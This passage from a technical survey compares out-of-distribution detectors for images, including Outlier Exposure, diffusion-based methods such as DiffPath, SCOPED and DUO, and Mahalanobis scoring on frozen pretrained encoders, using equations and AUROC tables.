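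The comparison leaves out Schirrmeister and colleagues' stronger version, which penalises the in-distribution Glow for giving general images a high likelihood. That version scored 0.986 on SVHN and 0.845 on CIFAR-100, about the same as the classifier. Much of the classifier's advantage therefore seems to come from training it to reject general images, which a generative model can also learn to do.

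### The training behind a count of zero

For colour images, the classifier is a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. Zhang and colleagues train it for 1,000 passes through the data on a V100 graphics card. If each pass covers the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and an equal number of base images, the network processes 100 million images. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as computationally efficient but give no training times, so how much time it saves over training two generative models is unknown.

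A smaller network may be enough for easy pairs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a 40-layer WideResNet of only twice the basic width for 100 passes, with two auxiliary images for every training image. Training covered 15 million images in total and needed at most 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. With a different collection of auxiliary images, this classifier scored 0.964 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

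Each new in-distribution dataset needs its own classifier, but the general images can be reused. At test time, the method runs one pass per image, with no gradients and no second model. A detector could use less compute only by sharing a network with another task.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues had already used auxiliary images to train detectors in 2018. Their method, Outlier Exposure, keeps a model's original task and adds a penalty for treating auxiliary images as familiar. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

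−log f_y(x) + λ · H(u, f(x′)),

where x is a training image with label y, x′ is an auxiliary image, f gives the class probabilities and u assigns 1/K to every class. The cross-entropy H is lowest when the classifier is completely undecided about x′. After training, a CIFAR-10 classifier should be confident about a cat and give each class about 10% for anything unfamiliar. The OOD score is the negative of the highest class probability.

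Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and applied the penalty in ten extra passes after ordinary training. This raised the AUROC from 0.918 to 0.984 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.879 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Even without auxiliary images, the classifier trained with labels scored higher on the near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, than Zhang and colleagues' label-free classifier (0.879 against 0.859). CIFAR-10's labels are informative about image content, unlike those in the thought experiment about the 100th pixel, where labels mislead the detector.

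In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Outlier Exposure appears much weaker, at 0.758 on SVHN and 0.685 on CIFAR-100. Those figures belong to a version without labels, which fine-tunes a PixelCNN++ for two passes. Its penalty,

max{0, D + NLL(x) − NLL(x′)},

uses the negative log-likelihood, NLL, and the number of pixels, D. It disappears once the auxiliary image's NLL exceeds the training image's by at least one unit per pixel. The version without labels is the right one to compare with another label-free method, and it improved greatly on the PixelCNN++'s original 0.158 for SVHN. It is not the best that Outlier Exposure can do.

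The labelled version contains a density-ratio estimate of its own. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that its ideal probability for class y is

p(in|x) · p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) / K,

where p(in|x) is the output of an ideal binary classifier. With ten classes, an image that is 80% likely to be in-distribution and, if so, 95% likely to be a cat gets 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78 for "cat". A high score requires both familiar content and a clear class.

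That requirement can cause false alarms. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin, trained with poker chips as auxiliary images. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so an ideal classifier is equally uncertain about that side and a poker chip, and its score cannot separate them. A binary classifier trained on coins and chips can.

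Variety matters more than number in the auxiliary images. Detection was almost as good when Hendrycks and colleagues used only 50,000 of them. In another test, they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to varying numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, summarises accuracy over all thresholds. The area rose from 0.785 with ten classes to 0.851 with thirty, and hardly rose after that.

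### Must the anomalies be known in advance?

Choi and colleagues, who applied WAIC to OOD detection, objected that a binary classifier learns the boundary between the training data and one particular set of anomalies, which someone has to specify before training. They call this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as with seizures, or when an adversary invents new ones.

In the credit-card test, a classifier trained on examples of fraud scored 0.991, compared with 0.947 for WAIC, which was trained only on normal transactions. The fraud in the test came from the same source as the fraud in training, so the result shows what a classifier can do when the anomalies are known.

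A classifier can fail completely on inputs from neither of the classes it was trained on. When Choi and colleagues trained a GAN's discriminator to distinguish FashionMNIST images from generated ones, it scored 0.451 on MNIST digits and 0 on random noise, which means it rated every noise image as more genuine than every FashionMNIST image.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used SVHN as the only auxiliary data for CIFAR-10. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, their binary classifier accepted no SVHN images, but it accepted 77% of CIFAR-100 images, 96% of LSUN scenes and all images of uniform noise.

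Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reply that density-based detectors also assume something about the anomalies. Bishop's rule amounts to a likelihood ratio with a constant base density, which is a bad assumption for images. On this view, the auxiliary images stand in for the unknown OOD source, and the remaining problem is to find a stand-in that works for many sources. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes such a stand-in as incorporating a person's subjective understanding of OOD data.

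The reply is logically sound, but only experiments can show whether a stand-in generalises. Outlier Exposure generalised well to inputs very unlike the training data. Exposing an SVHN classifier to natural photographs raised its AUROC on icons and emoji from 0.964 to 0.998, although the photographs contain nothing similar. Its effect on near-OOD pairs varied. It helped with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, but when the two were swapped, AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. For a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene, AUROC on 69 other kinds rose from 0.615 to 0.631.

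Zhang and Wischik suspect that real auxiliary images beat altered training images because the real ones resemble or overlap with the OOD test sets, and they leave open how well stand-ins generalise. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024) uses the same idea to mark unknown objects pixel by pixel, training a network directly on the ratio with a stand-in set of outliers. On most measures it outperformed mask-based models, which score whole regions instead of single pixels.

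### After 80 Million Tiny Images

The suspicion about overlap is strongest for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, because both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Removing the CIFAR classes from the auxiliary images keeps the test images out of training, but the remaining images were still collected and shrunk the same way as the test images.

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, who created that collection, withdrew it in mid-2020, apologised, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), a press release from the Irish research funder SFI, reports that the doctoral student Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, it also contained pornographic images, some taken without consent. In a statement quoted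 by The Next Web (2020), its creators blamed automated collection from a list of nouns and explained that the images were too small and too many to check by eye. Zhang and colleagues used a subset of the collection two years after its withdrawal.

Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the withdrawn collection with OpenImages, about 8.9 million photographs that they shrank to 32×32 pixels, and repeated their experiments with the old collection for comparison. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10. Its first row changes between the two sets of experiments because the researchers also varied the training images differently.

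| Detector | SVHN, with OpenImages | SVHN, with Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, with OpenImages | CIFAR-100, with Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class confidence, no auxiliary images | 0.935 | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.900 | 0.948 |
| Binary classifier trained alone | 0.964 | – | 0.586 | – |
| Binary classifier trained jointly with a label classifier | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.683 | 0.948 |

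On SVHN, the replacement works nearly as well as the original. On CIFAR-100, it adds almost nothing to ordinary class confidence. The binary classifier trained alone, the closest equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' detector, falls to 0.586 on CIFAR-100 and scores 0.501 in the reverse direction, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' scores of 0.859 and 0.644 may therefore depend heavily on their auxiliary images, although their larger network and longer training could also have helped.

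The classifier trained alone separated CIFAR-10 from new OpenImages photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. It had probably learned some incidental difference between the two collections, which would not help with CIFAR-100 because both CIFAR sets share their origin. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn of this problem. When they shrank the auxiliary images by a different method than the training images, the binary classifier reached 100% training accuracy but failed to detect other OOD data. Tiny Images has no such incidental difference, so the classifier has to learn what the photographs show.

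In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues knew of no established replacement that worked as well for the CIFAR datasets. For other datasets, the larger collection they were drawn from may still be available. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier on nine groups of animals from ImageNet and used the rest of ImageNet as auxiliary images. The classifier's binary output, trained jointly with the labels, scored 0.976 on flowers and 0.999 on cars, compared with 0.917 and 0.925 for the confidence of an ordinary classifier.

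## One diffusion model reused for many datasets

Zhang and colleagues' method requires training a new classifier for each in-distribution dataset. The detectors DiffPath and SCOPED each reuse one pretrained diffusion model across all datasets. They need only a small density estimate for each new dataset, but they have to pass every test image through the network several times.

### The score function

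A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image x, giving x_σ = x + σz, and a network D learns to estimate the original image from x_σ. It learns this for many noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming. The best possible estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_σ, weighted by how probable each one is. A classical identity connects this estimate to the density p_σ of the noisy images:

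∇ log p_σ(x_σ) = (D(x_σ) − x_σ) / σ².

The left side is the score function, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. It gives the change to the pixels that raises the density fastest. As a check in one dimension, suppose the clean values follow a standard Gaussian and σ = 1. A noisy value x then has variance 2, so the score function is −x/2. The best estimate of the clean value is x/2, so the right side is (x/2 − x)/1, which also equals −x/2.

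The score function is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the pixels, rather than the model's parameters as in the gradient methods covered earlier. Its length helps indicate how familiar an input is to the model. For the standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the score function is −x, so its length is close to 28 for nearly every sample and zero at the origin, the point of highest density. A detector that looks for unusual lengths would reject the origin, which lies outside the typical set.

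A denoiser gives the score function in one function evaluation, whereas computing a diffusion model's likelihood can take about 1,000. Likelihood also detects out-of-distribution data no better in diffusion models than in other generative models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) measured a likelihood AUROC of 0.091 for a CIFAR-10 diffusion model against SVHN.

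### MSMA: several noise levels, one model per dataset

*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) builds a detector, MSMA, from the length of the score function, ∇ log p. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, the score function should be long where the density p is low. But an outlier can lie on a flat stretch or a small local peak of the density, where ∇p is near zero and the score function is short.

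In their one-dimensional example, no single noise level catches every outlier. Familiar values lie around 10 and outliers around 30 and 50, with a small peak in the density near 50. Adding noise blurs the density. At noise levels of 0.1 and 10, the score function near 50 stays short. At a noise level of 20, the blur from the main group reaches 50 and the score function there lengthens, but some outliers nearer the main group now have the same score lengths as familiar values.

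MSMA therefore trains a score network on the in-distribution data and records the length of the score at ten noise levels. A small density model, such as a mixture of Gaussians, learns which combinations of the ten lengths are normal. DoSE uses the same method with different statistics.

At the lowest noise level alone, a FashionMNIST model gave MNIST digits about the same lengths as clothes. Using all ten levels separated them better, but the reported AUROC is still only about 0.69. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the reported AUROC is about 0.99, although *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lists 0.957 in a later comparison. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, MSMA scored 1.00 against LSUN scenes.

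### DiffPath: one model for every dataset

Heng and colleagues noticed that a diffusion model can turn images it was never trained on into noise. A diffusion model can generate an image by following a deterministic path from noise to image, and it can also follow that path back from image to noise. When they did this to CIFAR-10 and SVHN images with a model trained on ImageNet or CelebA, the results looked approximately like Gaussian noise, though some kept traces of the original image.

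DiffPath measures the shape of that path:

1. Move the image towards noise in a series of steps, ten in the published comparisons.
2. At each step, record the network's estimate of the noise, ε, which is the score function multiplied by −σ.
3. Compute the length of ε, which measures how fast the path moves, and the change in ε from one step to the next, which approximates how sharply it bends.
4. Add up the squares over all steps and take the square root.
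5. Look up the result in a density fitted to the same statistic for the in-distribution training images.

A new dataset requires only the fifth step. This step doesn't involve training the network, but every training image has to go through it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each needs ten evaluations, for a total of 500,000.

With a model trained on ImageNet, the speed statistic reached an AUROC of 0.856 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the bending statistic reached 0.965. Heng and colleagues computed these figures on the two training sets. A later version combines speed and bending information in six numbers.

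The case for sharing one model is empirical, because the theory behind DiffPath does not fully support it. Heng and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is a weighted sum, over noise levels, of the squared distance between their score functions. That result requires a separate score function for each distribution, but DiffPath has only one. It also concerns the distance between score functions, whereas DiffPath compares their lengths. In their example of two Gaussians with means a₀ and a₁, the path statistics are proportional to the lengths of a₀ and a₁. If the means are a and −a, the statistics are therefore identical however far apart the Gaussians are.

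### SCOPED: the score function against the curvature

Barkley and colleagues wanted a statistic that does not require following a whole path. SCOPED adds noise to the image at one chosen level and divides the squared length of the score function by the curvature of the log-density. With the sign reversed, so that s(x) = −∇ log p(x), the statistic is

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x), where κ(x) = tr(∇s(x)).

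The matrix ∇s contains the derivative of every component of s with respect to every pixel. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal, adds up how strongly the log-density bends downwards along each pixel's axis.

The numerator and denominator have the same average over data drawn from p. In one dimension, integration by parts gives

E[s′(x)] = ∫ p s′ dx = −∫ p′ s dx = ∫ p s² dx = E[s(x)²].

The second step assumes that p·s goes to zero far from the data, and the third uses p′ = −p·s, which holds by the definition of s. In more dimensions, the same calculation applies to each coordinate, and adding the results gives E[κ] = E[‖s‖²].

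For a Gaussian with variance σ² in d dimensions, s = x/σ² and κ = d/σ², so T = ‖x‖²/(dσ²). In the 784-dimensional example, T is close to 1 for nearly all samples and 0 at the origin. For other distributions, T is not guaranteed to be close to 1 for individual inputs, because the identity holds for averages. The curvature can be negative between two peaks of a density, for example.

The identity also holds only for data from the distribution whose score function the network has learned. Barkley and colleagues confirmed the identity on simulated robots, where a model trained on data from a robot that had learned to stand gave values near 1 for that robot's data and higher, more scattered values for data from a robot that had learned to walk. In the image tests, the network was trained on CelebA, so there is no reason to expect values near 1 for CIFAR-10. SCOPED handles this as DiffPath does,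 by fitting a KDE to the values of T for the in-distribution images and flagging test images whose values are rare.

### Estimating the trace

For a 32×32 colour image, ∇s has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. SCOPED avoids computing them with Hutchinson's estimator. Take a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

E[vᵀ J v] = Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ E[vᵢvⱼ] = Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ = tr(J),

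because E[vᵢvⱼ] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. As an example, let J have 3 and 2 on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places, so that its trace is 5. With v = (1, 1), the product is 7, and with v = (1, −1) it is 3. The average is 5.

Jv is a Jacobian-vector product (JVP), the rate at which the network's output changes as the input moves in direction v. Software can compute it without forming J, using about as much computation as one forward pass, and one random vector is often enough.

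SCOPED at one noise level therefore needs one forward pass and one JVP, or about two function evaluations. The default version uses two of the model's 1,000 noise levels and keeps the more suspicious result, so it needs about four evaluations. The two levels are step 1, which preserves fine detail, and step 300, which blurs some of it. Barkley and colleagues describe the reduction in evaluations as an order of magnitude, which is true compared with detectors that need hundreds or thousands. MSMA and DiffPath need ten, so the reduction compared with them is 2.5-fold. SCOPED's evaluations can also run at the same time, while DiffPath's steps must run one after another.

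### How SCOPED depends on its settings

SCOPED's default version scored 0.814 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.910 for DiffPath. SCOPED's accuracy varies a good deal with the noise level. At step 200 alone, it scored 0.964 on SVHN but only 0.280 on CelebA, and at step 300 alone, it scored 0.774 and 0.867. Barkley and colleagues chose their steps fairly, using the share of signal left in noisy in-distribution images. When they kept step 1 and moved the other step from 300 to 100, the two-step version's average over nine dataset pairs dropped from 0.892 to 0.778, although they call that version robust to the choice of steps.

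The published version also multiplies T by the sign (+1 or −1) of the sum of the score function's components. In effect, this sign records whether the model would make the image brighter or darker overall. It does not follow from the identity above. With the default steps, SCOPED scored 0.477 with the sign and 0.863 without it on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but 0.925 with it and 0.602 without it on CelebA against CIFAR-10. Because the sign can help or hurt this much, SCOPED's accuracy on a new dataset is hard to predict.

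### Does the shared model transfer?

SCOPED's comparison covers nine pairs of datasets, with CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA as the in-distribution data. The shared model was trained on CelebA, which is the in-distribution dataset in three pairs and the dataset the detector should flag in two more. On the four pairs without CelebA, the published figures average 0.882 for MSMA, which trains a model for each dataset, compared with 0.848 for DiffPath and 0.805 for SCOPED, which use the shared model. Sharing a model is somewhat less accurate on these pairs, but the drop is smaller than one might expect from a model trained only on faces.

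### EigenScore: uncertainty about the clean image

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, went back to training one diffusion model for each in-distribution dataset. Their detector measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image. The covariance of the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one follows from the denoiser's derivatives:

Cov[x | x_σ] = σ² ∇D(x_σ).

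If very different clean images could explain the same noisy image, a slight change to the noisy image can change the estimate a lot. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure the uncertainty in different directions. EigenScore estimates the three largest by repeatedly nudging the noisy image along a few directions and observing how the output changes. It then standardises their sum at each noise level and adds the results. The smaller eigenvalues are less useful because heavy noise makes them nearly equal.

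EigenScore does unusually well on the near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, at 0.884. Its average over 12 pairs was 0.869, but Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation data that included 500 OOD images. With the same five noise levels for every pair, the average fell to 0.834. The largest drop was on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, from 0.700 to 0.448.

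Their theoretical argument that a denoiser's average error is larger on OOD images than on in-distribution ones also has a gap. The proof compares two denoisers on the same images, but a detector applies one denoiser to two sets of images. A later paper, which Shoushtari co-wrote, derives the comparison for a single denoiser and finds that its average error can be larger on the in-distribution images.

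### DUO: reconstruction and sensitivity

That paper is by Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*. They split the difference in a denoiser's average error between OOD source Q and in-distribution source P into two parts:

error on Q − error on P = (difficulty of Q − difficulty of P) + mismatch.

The difficulty of a source is the error that its own ideal denoiser would make. The mismatch, which is never negative, is the extra error from using P's denoiser on Q. This decomposition has the same structure as the entropy equation for likelihoods. SVHN's house numbers are easy to denoise, and their lower difficulty can outweigh the mismatch. With models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the difference in difficulty. Reconstruction error alone therefore scored 0.148 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

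DUO also measures how sensitive the denoiser's output is to small changes in its input. Javid and colleagues illustrate this with in-distribution data on two parallel sheets and OOD data halfway between them. Heavy noise obscures which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts the middle, which happens to be right for the OOD points. But the prediction is also most sensitive there, because a slight shift toward either sheet makes that sheet the more probable source.

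The detector measures this sensitivity at a layer inside the network because later layers can weaken it. At each of three noise levels, it shifts the noisy image forward and backward along 32 random directions, and it adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. This takes 3 × 32 × 2 = 192 evaluations, and five reconstructions bring the total to 197.

Javid and colleagues use 500 in-distribution images to choose the layer, the noise levels and the weights of the two measures. To choose the layer without OOD data, they rotate and flip these images and find the layer where sensitivity changes most. This method assumes that orientation matters in the training data, and it does not always find the best layer. Using one real OOD dataset to help choose the layer and noise levels raised the average from 0.897 to 0.920.

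On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, sensitivity alone scored 0.988, and combining it with the reconstruction error scored 0.986. The reconstruction error helps elsewhere, for example on SVHN against CIFAR-10, where it raised the score from 0.861 to 0.995. DUO also scored 0.999 on two tests with larger images, where it used a model of human faces to detect animal faces and microscope images. Its weakest result was 0.544, on CIFAR-100 against CelebA.

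DUO needs a separate diffusion model trained on each in-distribution dataset. Javid and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave using DUO with a shared model to future work.

### Comparing the figures

The evaluations column counts a JVP as one evaluation. Barkley and colleagues averaged over nine pairs and Javid and colleagues over 12, so their averages cannot be ranked together.

| Detector | Diffusion model | Source of figures | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Average AUROC | Evaluations per image |
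|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | one per dataset | Barkley and colleagues | 0.957 | 0.928 (9 pairs) | 10 |
| DiffPath | one shared | Barkley and colleagues | 0.910 | 0.918 (9 pairs) | 10 |
| SCOPED, two noise levels | one shared | Barkley and colleagues | 0.814 | 0.892 (9 pairs) | 4 |
| SCOPED, one noise level | one shared | Barkley and colleagues | 0.774 | 0.884 (9 pairs) | 2 |
| DiffPath | one shared | Javid and colleagues | 0.729 | 0.784 (12 pairs) | 10 |
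| EigenScore | one per dataset | Javid and colleagues | 0.810 | 0.838 (12 pairs) | 7,000 |
| DUO | one per dataset | Javid and colleagues | 0.986 | 0.897 (12 pairs) | 197 |

The three extra pairs, which use CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, are hard. DUO averages 0.680 on them and 0.969 on the other nine. DiffPath does slightly better than DUO on the three, at 0.695, mainly because it detects CelebA, the dataset its model was trained on.

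Part of the discrepancy remains even on the nine pairs that both groups tested, where DiffPath averages 0.918 in one table and 0.813 in the other. For SVHN against CelebA, its score falls from 0.979 to 0.328. Both groups used models trained on CelebA, but of different types, and they resized the images differently. DoSE with Glow varies even more, from 0.928 over nine pairs to 0.693 over 12. Only figures from the same table are safe to compare, and even there small gaps mean little. The 12-pair tests used 500 images from each source, so an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017. DUO's lead over EigenScore on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, 0.657 to 0.642, is smaller than that.

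### What sharing saves and what it costs

For ten in-distribution datasets, MSMA, EigenScore and DUO need ten trained diffusion models, while DiffPath and SCOPED need one. A user who downloads that model, as Barkley and colleagues did, has no models to train, though this count again excludes the pretraining.

Sharing one diffusion model also helps when a system has to check each image against several datasets. DiffPath's statistic depends only on the shared model, so the same ten evaluations can be used to score an image under ten different density estimates, while ten DUO detectors would need 1,970 evaluations.

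For a single dataset, every detector here takes more computation at test time than Glow or PixelCNN++, which score an image in one pass. The extra wait depends on whether the evaluations can run in parallel. On an A100 graphics card, with one image at a time, DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, DiffPath 0.29 and EigenScore 9.48. DUO was about as fast as DiffPath despite using nearly 20 times as many evaluations, because its evaluations are mostly independent and can run at the same time, while DiffPath's have to run in sequence. The benefit of running evaluations in parallel would shrink in a system that screens many images at once, because other images would already be using the card's spare capacity.

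## Frozen pretrained encoders with a light detector

DiffPath and SCOPED reuse one pretrained diffusion model but must run it several times on each test image. A pretrained image encoder can also be reused, and it needs only one pass per image. The encoder stays frozen, so it isn't retrained for the new dataset, and a light detector works on its output. The similarity score λ in Kim and Yoon's experiments was already a detector of this kind, and it did slightly better without their flow than with it.

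### From an image to a distance

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224×224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. The network adds one more vector, the class token, and passes them all through a series of layers that update each vector using information from the others. After the last layer, the class token summarises the whole image and serves as the feature vector z, which has 768 values in a ViT-B, a medium-sized version.

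Training determines what the vector captures. Some encoders learn by predicting ImageNet labels. DINO-family encoders learn without labels, largely by matching the vectors for different crops of the same photograph. Two photographs of dogs can then have similar vectors even if few of their pixels match.

The group behind SCOPED tested a very simple detector on such vectors. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the feature vectors of unlabelled training images. The OOD score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

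S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This distance takes account of how the features vary together. Suppose there are only two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes

S(z) = (z₁² − 1.6 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.36.

The point (2, 2) scores 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, while (1, −1) scores 3.6/0.36 = 10, even though it is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance. The two features usually rise and fall together, so a point where they move in opposite directions is much more unusual.

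Apart from a constant, S is −2 times the log-density of a Gaussian with this mean and covariance. The detector therefore applies Bishop's rule to features instead of pixels. Earlier versions measured the distance to the nearest class mean, which requires labels. A single Gaussian needs no labels, but it can miss an unfamiliar image whose features fall midway between two classes, because those features may lie close to the overall mean and get a low score.

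Fitting the detector takes one pass over the training images and no gradient steps. For a ViT-B, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

### Results with the simple distance

Barkley and colleagues used the same nine dataset pairs as in their SCOPED paper. They shrank every image to 32×32 pixels and then enlarged it to the encoder's input size, so that a detector could not rely on differences in sharpness between the original files. The last column shows the average over all nine pairs.

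| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Nine-pair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B trained with labels | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.978 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 0.761 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.829 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S (smaller) | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.984 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L (larger) | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.994 |

(The paper prints 0.989 as the average in the first row, but the nine scores behind it average 0.978.)

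Every encoder has a higher average than DoSE and MSMA, which tied for the best average in the earlier SCOPED comparison at 0.928. The encoders need only one forward pass and no generative model. The gain is largest on the near-OOD pair, where DoSE scored 0.571 and MSMA 0.615.

CIFAR-10 against SVHN remains the hardest of the nine pairs for DINOv1 and DINOv2, although both score 1.000 when the datasets are swapped. With DINOv2, SVHN's house numbers are harder to detect than CIFAR-100 images. This asymmetry resembles the one in pixel likelihoods and may have a similar cause. A Gaussian wide enough to cover ten varied classes could also cover a compact group of house numbers. Barkley and colleagues did not test this explanation, nor did they test FashionMNIST against MNIST.

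A larger encoder does not help on every pair. From ViT-S to ViT-L, DINOv3 gains 0.106 on CIFAR-100 and loses 0.014 on SVHN.

Most of the nine pairs are now too easy to distinguish encoders well. Barkley and colleagues therefore added a test with ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as the in-distribution data and two near-OOD collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, as the OOD data. DINOv3 ViT-S scored 0.714 on SSB-hard and 0.700 on NINCO, while ViT-L scored 0.865 and 0.908. Encoder size matters far more here than on the nine pairs, and even the largest encoder still makes many errors.

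### ReSCOPED: a small diffusion model on the features

A Gaussian describes only the overall spread of the features. ReSCOPED, the second detector in the paper, is meant to capture local structure that the Gaussian misses. It trains a diffusion model on the feature vectors and evaluates each new vector with SCOPED's score-to-curvature ratio.

The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one graphics card. ReSCOPED needs one model per dataset, like DUO or a full-size Glow. Testing an image takes one pass through the encoder, one through the diffusion model and one Jacobian-vector product.

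The detector also works on text, with the average of a language model's internal vectors over a sentence as its input. In the table below, CLINC150 tests whether the detector can identify user requests outside a known set of intents, and SST tests whether it can identify sentences from a different collection of texts. BERT is an older language model, and Qwen3 is a newer family.

| Test | Encoder | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
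|---|---|---|---|
| Nine image pairs | DINOv1 ViT-B | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| | DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| | DINOv3 ViT-L | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| ImageNet-200, two near-OOD sets | DINOv3 ViT-S | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| | DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| | DINOv3 ViT-L | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| CLINC150 | BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| SST | BERT | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.939 | 0.764 |
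| | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.951 | 0.949 |

ReSCOPED beats the simple distance in two rows, by 0.037 with the medium-sized DINOv3 on ImageNet-200 and by 0.024 with BERT on CLINC150. In the other rows it is level or behind, sometimes far behind. With the largest encoder in each family, the two detectors differ by at most 0.005. On the nine image pairs this is weak evidence that they are equally good, because both score close to 1. But the ImageNet-200 and CLINC150 scores are low enough for a larger difference to show, so the diffusion model adds almost nothing to a strong encoder.

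Barkley and colleagues chose ReSCOPED's noise level, about 0.09, using SVHN against CelebA, which is also one of the nine benchmark pairs. ReSCOPED scores 1.000 on that pair with DINOv3 ViT-B, but leaving the pair out would lower the average by only about 0.002. Accuracy also stayed high over a broad range of noise levels in 59 combinations of encoder and task. Still, they used OOD data to choose the noise level, while the Mahalanobis detector needed none.

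ReSCOPED with DINOv3 ViT-L scored 0.943 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.657 for DUO. That is close to the results of large transformers fine-tuned with labels, which earlier work had considered important for near-OOD detection. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) even reports that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets.

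### Likelihood on encoder features

A Gaussian works well on features, and a deep generative model of them might work better. Kirichenko and colleagues had already raised RealNVP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.73 by training it on features. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model on feature vectors and scores each image by its log-likelihood. The paper argues that likelihood is a sound score but fails on pixels because background and low-level detail dominate there.

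The in-distribution data were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets. It compares the likelihood with a nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance from an image's features to the k-th closest training vector.

| Frozen encoder | Training of the encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | fills in hidden patches | 0.638 | 0.666 |
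| DINOv1 | no labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | no labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ViT-B | labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-50d (convolutional) | labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| BiT (convolutional) | labels | 0.817 | 0.852 |

Switching the encoder from MAE to DINOv2 raises the likelihood detector's AUROC by 0.294, while the two detectors never differ by more than 0.065 on the same encoder. Likelihood on features can still fail badly. With MAE, which learns to reconstruct pixels, it scored 0.414 on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals.

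The density model took 12 minutes to train on an RTX 4090 and scored 1,500 feature vectors a second. With DINOv2's features, models that fitted the in-distribution data better also detected OOD images better. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they degraded a Gaussian model of a classifier's features, so the relation between fit and detection depends on the features and the density model.

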